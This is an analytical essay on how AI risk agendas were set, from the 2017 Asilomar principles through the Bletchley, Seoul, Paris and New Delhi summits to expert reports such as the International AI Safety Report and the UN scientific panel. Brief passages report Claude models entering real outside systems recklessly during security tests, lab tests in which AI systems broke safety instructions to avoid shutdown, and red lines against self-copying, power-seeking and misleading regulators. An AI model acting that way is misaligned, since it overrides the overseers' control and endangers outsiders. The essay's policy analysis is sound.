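Even 90% support for a principle could hide disagreement about what it implied, and the list of principles doesn't show this. "Capability Caution", which passed, says that because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it as a scientist but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI might come very soon. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI than about a machine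 turning on people by itself.

### Which present harms were in the documents

Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that the principles drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, including poor labour conditions, inequality, surveillance, racism and sexism, environmental damage and the growing power of companies. The main documents of the three meetings covered some of these subjects. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab reproduces the principles.

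| Harm | 2009 interim report | 2015 research priorities | 2017 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes, in two principles |
| Job losses | No | Yes | Only as a call to share prosperity |
| Autonomous weapons | As an ethical question | Yes | Yes, against an arms race |
| Criminal or hostile misuse | Yes | Yes, under security | In general terms |
| Discrimination | No | No heading of its own | No |
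| Worse working conditions, environmental damage | No | No | No |

Only five of the 23 principles are listed under longer-term issues. Thirteen are about ethics and values, but several of those, such as the one on aligning AI with human values, apply as much to future systems as to present ones.

Discrimination is the most revealing omission from the principles. The organisers of the 2017 conference knew about the subject, because the question for the last morning was partly how to make algorithms "more fair". One of the principles includes a similar question, but only about making legal systems fairer. It is unclear which wording came first. The 90% threshold seems unlikely to explain the omission, since few guests would have opposed a sentence against discriminatory software. More probably, nobody proposed one, or the organisers thought that a general principle about human dignity and rights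 already covered discrimination.

### Capture, or a late hearing

Blue and Hogan think a small, wealthy network captured the agenda of the 2017 conference. They say the Future of Life Institute used Asilomar's reputation to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority. They also think the process kept the public out and helped companies control how governments would regulate AI. They quote Paul Berg, who warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this kind of meeting.

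They wrongly put attendance at over 1,000, about six times the number on the organisers' list. They also wrongly name Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, among the absent scholars, though she is in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, whose work on AI's environmental impact they cite, was on a panel. But the other five critics they name, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, are not on the list, and two or three critics among 157 guests could do little to change what the conference adopted.

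The funding supports a sceptical reading better than the guest list does. Tallinn co-founded both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, and he and both organisations helped to pay for the Puerto Rico conference. A guest then gave $10 million, the institute ran the grant competition, and the largest award went to the Cambridge centre and its Oxford counterpart. Nobody hid any of this, and a review panel judged the proposals. But a sceptic could reasonably say that the same few people raised the alarm, wrote the research agenda and received some of the money.

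The other reading is that the network drew attention to a risk the field had neglected. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review* claims that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the Puerto Rico conference. The institute organized that conference and had reason to praise it, but the 2009 report supports the claim, since the field's own panel had recommended reassuring the public. Open Philanthropy called the 2015 competition the first explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Established institutions might have taken up the subject anyway, though probably later, since Horvitz had already turned the 2009 panel into a long-running study at Stanford (*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, 2014).

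Most present harms did not fade from the agenda as the network's influence grew, which suggests that the network had not captured the agenda at their expense. Job losses were missing from the sceptics' report in 2009 but had their own session in 2015. Autonomous weapons went from a passing example to a funded project. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) also describes the institute's work with Russell and the AI researcher Toby Walsh on an open letter about such weapons. Discrimination was already missing in 2009, before the institute existed, so its absence seems to be due more to what AI researchers in general overlooked than to longtermism.

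This comparison cannot settle who should have set the agenda. The network invited the guests, and critics could fairly accuse it of capturing the agenda even if it added a real risk and removed none. The comparison also covers only three short documents, and a topic can stay on a list while money and prestige go to other topics.

Discrimination meets the first three conditions for a dropped risk in 2017, at least in the principles. The fourth is harder to establish because the principles were voluntary, and a rule that relied on their omission of discrimination is difficult to name. The grants had more direct consequences because they determined who was paid to do research. But people who studied discrimination could apply to funders in law, social science and computer science, while before 2015 a mainstream academic who wanted to study the control of very capable AI had almost nowhere to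 apply.

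## How host governments changed the list of AI risks

Governments became the main hosts of AI safety meetings in November 2023, when Britain invited ministers, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park. South Korea, France and India hosted later summits in the series. These governments had national industries to promote and allies to keep on good terms with, unlike the organisers of the Puerto Rico and Asilomar meetings. The list of risks changed at each summit.

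| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's aim | Agree on the risks of the most advanced models | Balance those risks against AI's benefits | Greener AI in the public interest | Spread AI's benefits to all countries |
| Themes | Misuse, loss of control | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Public service, work, culture, trust, governance | Seven, including access, skills, science and growth |
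| Guests | 27 foreign governments, 40 industry bodies, 46 academic or civil society bodies, 7 international bodies | 20 governments, 18 industry, 9 academic or civil society, 3 international | All these sectors, plus artists | Hundreds of thousands of people, including the public |
| Text endorsed by | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 60 countries, without Britain or the US | 91 countries and organisations |
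| Risks added or made more specific | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control | Weapons, evasion of human oversight, energy use | Market concentration, effects on jobs | None; energy use stayed |
| Risks left out or left to others | Bias, misinformation, automation | Bias, disinformation | Misuse, loss of control | Nearly all |

### Who got a place at Bletchley Park

The British government planned for about 100 people at its AI Safety Summit. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, who ran the investment firm Entrepreneur First and was helping to organise the summit, said in early October that the venue was small and the discussion needed a tight focus. He expected a rough split between cabinet ministers, academics, civil society and the heads of companies working on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at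 a given time.

Clifford also defended his choice of companies. Because the summit was about frontier risk, he wrote, "it's appropriate that the company attendees are those building the most powerful models" (quoted in Tech Monitor). He was responding to the concern that start-ups might suspect the large firms of shutting out competitors. He said he instead wanted more scrutiny for companies that build dangerous systems and more freedom for the rest.

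This argument was sound but incomplete. A government that wants to test unreleased models has to talk to the companies that have them. On the second day, those companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

But the government did not follow Clifford's rule. Its list of confirmed attendees, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes Salesforce, Sony, the defence company Helsing and the trade association techUK, none of which was building frontier models. Half of the 40 industry guests had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The list included no trade union, though about 150 people attended, 50% more than Clifford had planned for.

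On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Connected by Data and Open Rights Group coordinated it. According to Cantwell-Corn, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, the signatories included Amnesty International, Privacy International and union federations representing tens of millions of workers. They wrote that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". Their examples of harm included "being fired from your job by algorithm" and an unfair loan decision based on a person's postcode.

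Clifford made his argument about four weeks before the letter, so he was not replying to it. His argument also could not have answered the letter, because a rule for choosing companies does not explain why unions were absent.

The criticism that big technology companies dominated the summit is only partly fair. Academic and civil society bodies slightly outnumbered industry on the guest list, which included two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. But many of these 46 bodies were universities or research institutes, and a few, such as the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, had long funded work on extreme risks. The signatories' description of civil society's involvement as "selective and limited" fits the list better than the word "exclusion" in the press release.

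The government consulted more widely before the summit. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the minister responsible held a roundtable with civil society groups, officials answered questions on social media, and the government partnered with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society on four official events. None of these partners was a union or a rights group. The government published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, more than five weeks before the first event, so the people it consulted could more easily influence how the objectives were discussed than what they were.

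Some of the critics who got in also objected. Twelve participants (seven organisations and five individuals) signed a statement in the AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing regulation*. They asked governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing and set rules for liability. One of the seven organisations was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works mainly on extreme risks, so support for regulation extended beyond people who thought those risks were overblown.

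The signatories admitted that they were "a limited few" and could not speak for everyone affected by AI. Admitting this was a better response to being a token guest than staying away, as Jonathan Beckwith did from Asilomar in 1975.

### A narrow scope and a wider discussion

Critics also distrusted the word "frontier". In July 2023 four AI companies had used it for models that exceed the best existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that exempted current models from regulation, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The British government partly answered this objection by defining frontier models as those that "match or exceed" the best available, which included the strongest products already on sale. This definition still left out most ordinary software that sorts job applications or scores loans.

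The guests widened the discussion at the summit. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth dealt with AI's effects on society, including elections, crime and inequality. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, one of the twelve people and organisations who signed the statement, chaired it. According to the chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), this group called the social risks of known models "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Participants across both days wanted current harms tackled as urgently as frontier risks.

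On the first day of the summit, governments agreed a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories called fairness, privacy and "bias mitigation" critically important, and welcomed other bodies' work on them. But their agenda for further action covered only frontier risk, so it gave campaigners against discrimination no commitments to hold ministers to.

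Britain had left harms such as discrimination to other forums, naming the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process. CSIS, an American think tank, lists nine countries at Bletchley that belonged to none of the OECD, the G7 and the Global Partnership, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia. Of the nine, only Ukraine was in the Council of Europe. Kenya's minister, for example, could discuss loss of control at Bletchley but had no vote in the forums Britain had named for discrimination. UNESCO and the United Nations also worked on AI ethics and included all nine countries, but the UK government did not mention either when it explained the summit's scope.

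The guest list also seems to have narrowed the discussion of frontier risk. The British government attributed misuse to "non-state actors", and CSIS found that the talks on cyberattacks kept to that description, although officials in Washington worried a great deal about the Chinese state. The hosts had made an effort to invite China and could hardly begin by accusing it of spying. The 1975 organisers had a similar problem with their Soviet guests. Military use of AI also got little attention at Bletchley, and participants pointed to a separate conference on it that the Netherlands and South Korea had held that February.

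The experts who reviewed *Frontier AI*, the UK government's background paper for the summit, had more varied views than the summit's scope suggests. They included Yoshua Bengio, who is prominent for warning about catastrophic risk, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The reviewers only commented on the draft, and the government said the paper did not represent their views. Summit participants also agreed to support a larger scientific report led by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

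### More themes and fewer critics in Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in May 2024. In The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*, Song Sang-hoon, a Korean official, said the hosts would present safety, innovation and inclusion as joint goals, "expanding beyond AI safety alone". The Korea Times (2024) reported that the hosts wanted a balanced discussion of AI's risks and benefits.

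Even with the added themes, ministers at Seoul were more specific about frontier risk than at Bletchley. In the full statement, included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they named two severe dangers: models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

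In Seoul, ministers also added some current concerns, including AI's energy use, retraining for workers and protection for intellectual property. But bias and disinformation, both named in the Bletchley Declaration, do not appear in the Seoul texts. Ministers did promise to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", a phrase broad enough to include both.

What the hosts meant by inclusion may partly explain this. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes it as the fair sharing of AI's "opportunities and benefits". The Seoul text offered much more to a country that cannot afford computing power than to a woman wrongly rejected by a lender's software.

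The guest list became less inclusive. Academic and civil society bodies made up 38% of the organisations and governments on the Bletchley list, but only nine of 50, or 18%, on the Seoul list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Industry outnumbered them two to one at Seoul. The Ada Lovelace Institute was on both lists, but AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, are not on the Seoul list.

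These figures are rough because the Seoul list omits eight countries whose ministers endorsed the statement, and it may omit other guests. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* says the hosts followed the Bletchley invitation list, so some organisations may have chosen not to come. The meeting was smaller and half of it was online, so few campaigners would have flown to Korea for it.

### The opposite complaint in Paris

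By February 2025, people worried about frontier risk were the ones who felt shut out. France, with India as co-chair, called its meeting the AI Action Summit. The summit aimed to make AI more widely available, greener and subject to inclusive global governance, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). More than 800 people had joined preparatory groups. The hosts invited artists and non-governmental organisations as well as governments and companies, and used the event to advertise France's 600 AI start-ups.

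Safety was the whole subject at Bletchley and one of three themes in Seoul. In Paris it came under "Trust in AI", one of five themes. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* interpreted this as a deliberate attempt to broaden the conversation beyond safety. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *Leaked*.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, obtained a draft of the summit statement dated 30 January. The draft did not mention the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready by then. The drafters praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing safety and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but set no further tasks. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called the text "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk".

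The draft moved frontier risk down the agenda and covered jobs, energy, market concentration and threats to reliable information. Signatories of the 2023 open letter might have expected to prefer this agenda, but on jobs and energy it mostly promised "observatories" to study the effects, and it made no firm promises to workers or borrowers. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation, welcomed the energy observatory but still wanted stronger efforts against both "systemic risks and group-based harms".

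The thresholds were a task for governments, and ministers had linked them to Paris by name. Otherwise, a French official could fairly have defended a broad summit with Britain's argument from 2023, saying that other bodies now handled frontier safety. Bengio's group had published its report, and several countries had set up AI safety institutes to test models.

Sixty countries, including China, signed the final statement, but Britain and the United States refused, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to Law Gazette. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American government gave no official reason, but Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. He also warned that too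 much regulation could kill the industry. His speech suggests that the United States would have objected to a text with more rules, whereas Britain found this one too vague.

Some people doubted the British explanation. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration. Yet a British AI trade body welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work with American partners. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, had advised that Britain should consider declining to sign if the Americans did.

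Five months later, Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated the official reason almost word for word in a letter to another member of the House of Lords, and pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Those signatures make it less likely that Britain was avoiding anything the Americans might dislike.

### What New Delhi put first

India hosted the next summit in February 2026. It was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Hundreds of thousands of people attended over six days, and the organisers admitted the public for about the first two. According to Perrigo (2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*), the event was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for Indian technology as a diplomatic meeting.

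The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, puts development first, under the motto "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Its themes are access to AI, economic growth, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. The words "risk", "safety" and "rights" do not appear in that text. The closest it comes is to say that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important, before supporting "industry-led voluntary measures". Participants took note of several voluntary projects. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that they made no concrete commitments.

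The large attendance made almost no difference to the declaration, because governments had settled the text before the summit opened. A draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final version almost word for word. Several speakers raised dangers at the summit. Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for watermarks on AI-generated content and more vigilance about child safety, according to PMIndia's *PM shares the glimpses of inauguration of AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away and warned of a global totalitarian regime. None of these concerns is in the declaration.

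Neither camp from 2023 got what it wanted. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, told Perrigo she was "still waiting for discussions on job eliminations, power infrastructure, and impact on artists". India's large technology workforce may be unusually exposed to AI that writes software, but participants said little about this risk. The declaration instead lists guiding principles and a "playbook" for retraining.

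There is still a good case for India's priorities. A country without affordable computing power or models in its own languages will miss much of what AI can do for its schools and hospitals. The earlier summits had spent little time on these problems. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, liked that the motto made it "credible to talk about happiness, welfare, and flourishing". But India could have kept that emphasis and added a paragraph on what might go wrong.

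*New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), published by the Indian government information site Vikaspedia, counts 91 endorsing countries and organisations, including Britain, the United States, China and Russia. During the summit, Michael Kratsios of the White House had said, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The declaration did not conflict with that position because its measures were voluntary and respected national sovereignty. It might have had fewer signatures otherwise.

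Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi statement is hard to reconcile with its refusal to sign the Paris one. Britain had objected that the Paris statement was too vague about governance and national security, but the New Delhi statement was vaguer. Perhaps British ministers had stopped expecting much from these declarations, or did not want to offend India. The American position may also have influenced Britain's decision in Paris more than the government admitted, since the United States signed this time too. The public documents don't show which explanation is right.

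The Seoul thresholds are the best candidate for something that dropped out of the series. Ministers had written down the dangers, and the same governments could have raised them again, but neither the Paris draft nor the New Delhi Declaration mentions the thresholds. It is harder to show that later decisions depended on this omission, because some companies had meanwhile published safety frameworks with their own thresholds. However, companies can change those thresholds without asking a minister.

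### Were frontier risks speculative?

The signatories of the 2023 letter had called Bletchley "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, but the summit's roundtable on loss of control was cautious in its claims about them. Its participants thought the systems of the time were "relatively easily controlled", because they needed human prompting, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the real world. They expected future models to improve in all three respects, but did not know whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control.

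Less than three years later, AI agents were acting in the real world in ways nobody had intended. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. It described them that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to conceal anything in these four cases.

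The incidents fall short of full loss of control, because people made the first mistake and were able to stop the models afterwards. They show that capable models can misread where they are and cause trouble for outsiders, though not that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The Bletchley roundtable had recommended testing models in secure environments, but in these cases the security of the test environment failed.

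The harms in the open letter also persist. In a test for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good in October 2026, weeks before the American midterm elections, seven chatbots gave wrong or outdated answers to 14% of practical questions about voting. NPR reported the result that November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. An error about a polling place can keep someone from voting, even when no malicious actor or superintelligence is involved.

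Some harms belong on both lists. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian influence campaign that used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Some of the claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. A Bletchley delegate could call the fake documents misuse, and a campaigner could call them disinformation.

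Unfair dismissals and loan refusals are harder to count than computer break-ins, which makes them easy to underrate when comparing the two sides' evidence. A company usually finds out that somebody has entered its computers, but a rejected borrower may never learn that software made the decision. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, asked whether a faulty algorithm that took away an old man's healthcare plan was not "existential for him".

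The organisers of the Bletchley summit were right to take frontier risks seriously before any incident had demonstrated them, and they were roughly right about what would change. Their critics were right that AI was already causing harm and that governments could use existing laws against it, but wrong to treat frontier risks as too remote for a summit.

The position of the twelve people and organisations who signed the statement at Bletchley has probably held up best. They did not dismiss future risks, and wrote that "companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework". In 2026 Anthropic operated the models, was the first to disclose these four incidents, and wrote the assessment. It deserves credit for publishing an unflattering assessment, but an independent investigator with a legal right to the data would have been more convincing. The same applies whether the case is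 a break-in or a biased loan decision.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Switzerland and Britain will each write a new list of AI risks in 2027. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June, and Britain will preside over the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and India. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

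This puts loss of control back at the top of a British agenda. The change was quick. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. The plan is also more practical than a warning about extinction. Countries that agreed to disclose incidents would learn about the next accidental break-in sooner, and independent checks would meet one of the demands civil society made at Bletchley.

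Discrimination, surveillance and job losses are not among the four headings. Independent checks could cover biased software if the drafters chose, and "beneficial use" could cover almost anything. Britain's 2023 summit agenda left bias and automation partly to domestic policy. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in December 2026 in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. British equality and data protection law already covers some of these harms, but new domestic rules for the rest may now have to wait for an international agreement.

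The G20 also leaves out most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, though it includes the United States and China, which matter most for frontier models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that AI development is so concentrated in the United States, and to a lesser extent China, that other countries have little leverage over it. Burnham will therefore need the agreement of an American government that in February 2026 rejected global governance of AI. He may be tempted to get it as India did, with a text that requires very little of the countries endorsing it.

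## What expert AI reports and closed dialogues count as in scope

Scientists who write an expert report usually include a scope clause near the front that lists what they left out, which gives critics a text to dispute. Ministers drafting a summit declaration don't have to include one. Four expert bodies have tried to define the risks of advanced AI since 2023: the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Yoshua Bengio has had a leading role in all four, yet they cover quite different risks.

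### How a written scope comes about

The British government commissioned Bengio to chair a report on advanced AI, which it announced at the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The terms of reference, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the Chair "final decision-making authority" over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, down to the wording. Governments that had attended the summit nominated an advisory panel, which had to meet at least twice to comment on drafts.

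These governments could therefore give their views but had no veto. If the panel could not agree, the Chair decided, and members who still objected to the near-final version could have their views printed in a footnote or appendix. The five opponents at Asilomar in 1975 had no comparable option. But the rule helps members who dislike a sentence more than those who think a chapter is missing, because by the near-final draft it is too late to write one.

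Panel members are also meant to "share and promote the findings" at home, according to the members' page of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. This probably leads more governments to read the report, but it may also make members reluctant to publish a dissent.

### The International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025, covers only general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, because this type had advanced fastest and its risks were less well understood. The contributors acknowledged that "narrow" AI, which performs one specific task, can lead to biased hiring, car crashes and harmful medical advice, and that armed forces use it in lethal autonomous weapons. They wrote that such topics were "covered in other fora" and "outside the scope of this report",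 but did not name the fora.

This rule sorts hazards by type of software rather than by harm. A chatbot that gave a woman worse career advice than a man was in scope, but a specialised program that rejected her job application was not. The writers could still cite evidence about such programs. Treating autonomous weapons as narrow AI also left it unclear whether a general-purpose model that helps an army choose targets would be in scope.

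The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), adds a second filter by limiting its scope to "emerging risks", which it defines as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". The number of risks with their own section fell from 13 to eight.

| Type of risk | In both editions | Only in 2025 | Only in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harmful fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | None | None |
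| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems, loss of control | Bias | None |
| Effects of widespread use | Labour market | Research gap between countries, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Human autonomy |

In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues say that the scope is narrower than in 2025 and give bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what they removed. They don't mention that they also removed the sections on market concentration and the research gap between countries. But the foreword by Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, lists "concentration of power" among the challenges that the edition reviews.

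The edition's "emerging" risks include some that already hurt people, such as scams and fake intimate images. Bengio and colleagues say they concentrated on the issues that scientists understand least. That is a fair reason to drop bias, which researchers have documented for years, but a weaker one to drop the environment, since five months later the UN panel listed AI's use of energy, water and minerals among its evidence gaps, for lack of standard measurements.

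Their other reason for excluding these risks was to complement broader assessments, including the UN panel's. That panel had a mandate but no members while they were writing, so they were leaving the risks to a body that had not yet met.

A reader who starts with the executive summary will learn that the edition is about emerging risks, but not which risks it dropped. The footnote about those is two pages earlier, in a section about the report itself, and a busy minister could easily skip that section.

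### Research that rivals can share

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They came from universities, government safety institutes and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing helped plan the meeting. Russell and Tegmark had both served on the committee for the 2015 Puerto Rico conference. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates the resulting Singapore Consensus to 8 May 2025.

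The participants sorted the research into three areas: assessing the risks of an AI system, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling systems once they are in use. The areas are meant to back each other up. If developers fail to train a dangerous behavior out of a model, an assessment may reveal it before release, and if the assessment misses it, monitoring may catch it afterwards.

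All three are technical, and the participants paid particular attention to problems where competitors gain little from secrecy. They compared AI developers to rival aircraft manufacturers, who share safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry. A better test for whether a model can help someone build a weapon is useful to both the US and Chinese governments, and neither loses much if the other has it too.

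Looking for problems that rivals are willing to study together is a sensible way to find research that will happen, but those problems don't fairly represent the dangers. Two governments that both use AI to watch their citizens have a common interest in leaving surveillance out, and they cannot easily cooperate on a hazard that each blames on the other.

A report for the China-based World Internet Conference contains an example of such a hazard. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) complain that some countries seek strategic advantage through "export controls and technological blockades", and argue that this weakens the world's response to AI risks. American officials consider their chip controls a safety measure and would have been very unlikely to sign that sentence, so it would have been a poor choice for the Singapore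 text even if it were true.

### Red lines among senior scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller and more private. Bengio and Russell convened the first in England in October 2023 with two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. At most a few dozen people attend, many of them eminent scientists from China, North America and Europe. Russell, Yao and Zhang were also senior advisers to both editions of the International AI Safety Report, so the dialogues are not an independent check on it.

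The participants concentrate on extreme risks, those that could cause a catastrophe. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help;
- taking actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
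- carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

These proposals are much more specific than anything in the New Delhi Declaration. Recent evidence also makes them look less hypothetical. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

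Apart from weapons design, the red lines are about what an AI system does by itself, so they don't cover a government or company that uses an obedient system to harm people. For example, the line on power forbids an AI system to gather power for itself, but a firm could use AI to dominate an economy without crossing it. Discrimination would also be hard to turn into a red line, because it comes in degrees and courts in different countries define it differently.

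Participants in the dialogues record agreement by signing a statement. Because the meetings are closed, a Chinese scientist can probably speak more freely about loss of control there than at a public summit, but outsiders see only what all the signatories could accept. They can't tell whether a hazard missing from the statement was discussed and rejected, forgotten, or too awkward to raise.

### The UN panel and military AI

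The UN panel has the most formal rules of the four. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (August 2025) provides for 40 members serving three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General had to hold an open call and recommend candidates, and the Assembly then appointed the members. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, none could work for the UN, and all had to disclose conflicts of interest.

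More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations. The panel has 19 women and 21 men. Its members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

Governments still had considerable control over who got in. Global Partners Digital, a digital-rights organisation that had followed the negotiations closely, complained in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that an early draft had proposed an independent committee to help oversee the selection, but that the next draft put states in charge.

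Successive drafts also tightened the limit on military AI:

1. In the second revised draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the diplomats mentioned the "non-military domain" only to describe an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact.
2. In the third draft, the United Nations negotiators wrote that the resolution itself "focuses on artificial intelligence in the non-military domain".
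3. In the fourth, dated July 2025, the United Nations negotiators extended the limit to the panel's own activities, and the Assembly kept this wording.

The final text limits the panel's activities to "the non-military domain". The drafts don't show who wanted this limit or why. In June, when the wording was still loose, Global Partners Digital had warned that the limit might exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses.

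The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because it suspected the Russian member of a conflict of interest. The British delegate asked the members to agree on how to handle disagreements and to publish the procedure.

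The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The members described the text as a "broad consensus" and added that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This caveat is honest, but readers cannot tell from it which points divided the members.

The panel's list of risks is much wider than the 2026 safety report's. Besides loss of control, cyberattacks and biological misuse, it includes sexual abuse material, surveillance, discrimination, election interference, and the concentration of computing power in a few firms and countries. The members still describe their list as a selection of "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks.

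The members interpreted the military limit strictly, excluding autonomous weapons and also chemical and biological misuse of AI "to the extent that they concern military domain". As at Bletchley, the scope therefore includes a terrorist who uses AI to make a germ weapon but not an army that does the same. The members explain this near the end of the report, under "Scope of mandate", but don't mention it in the executive summary. They also leave surveillance out of the summary, although they describe it in the body as capable of monitoring whole populations.

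### Does a wider membership bring a wider list?

At first sight, groups that draw on more countries seem to list more risks. The UN panel, whose members come from 37 countries, has the longest list, and the International Dialogues, which draw on the fewest countries, have the shortest.

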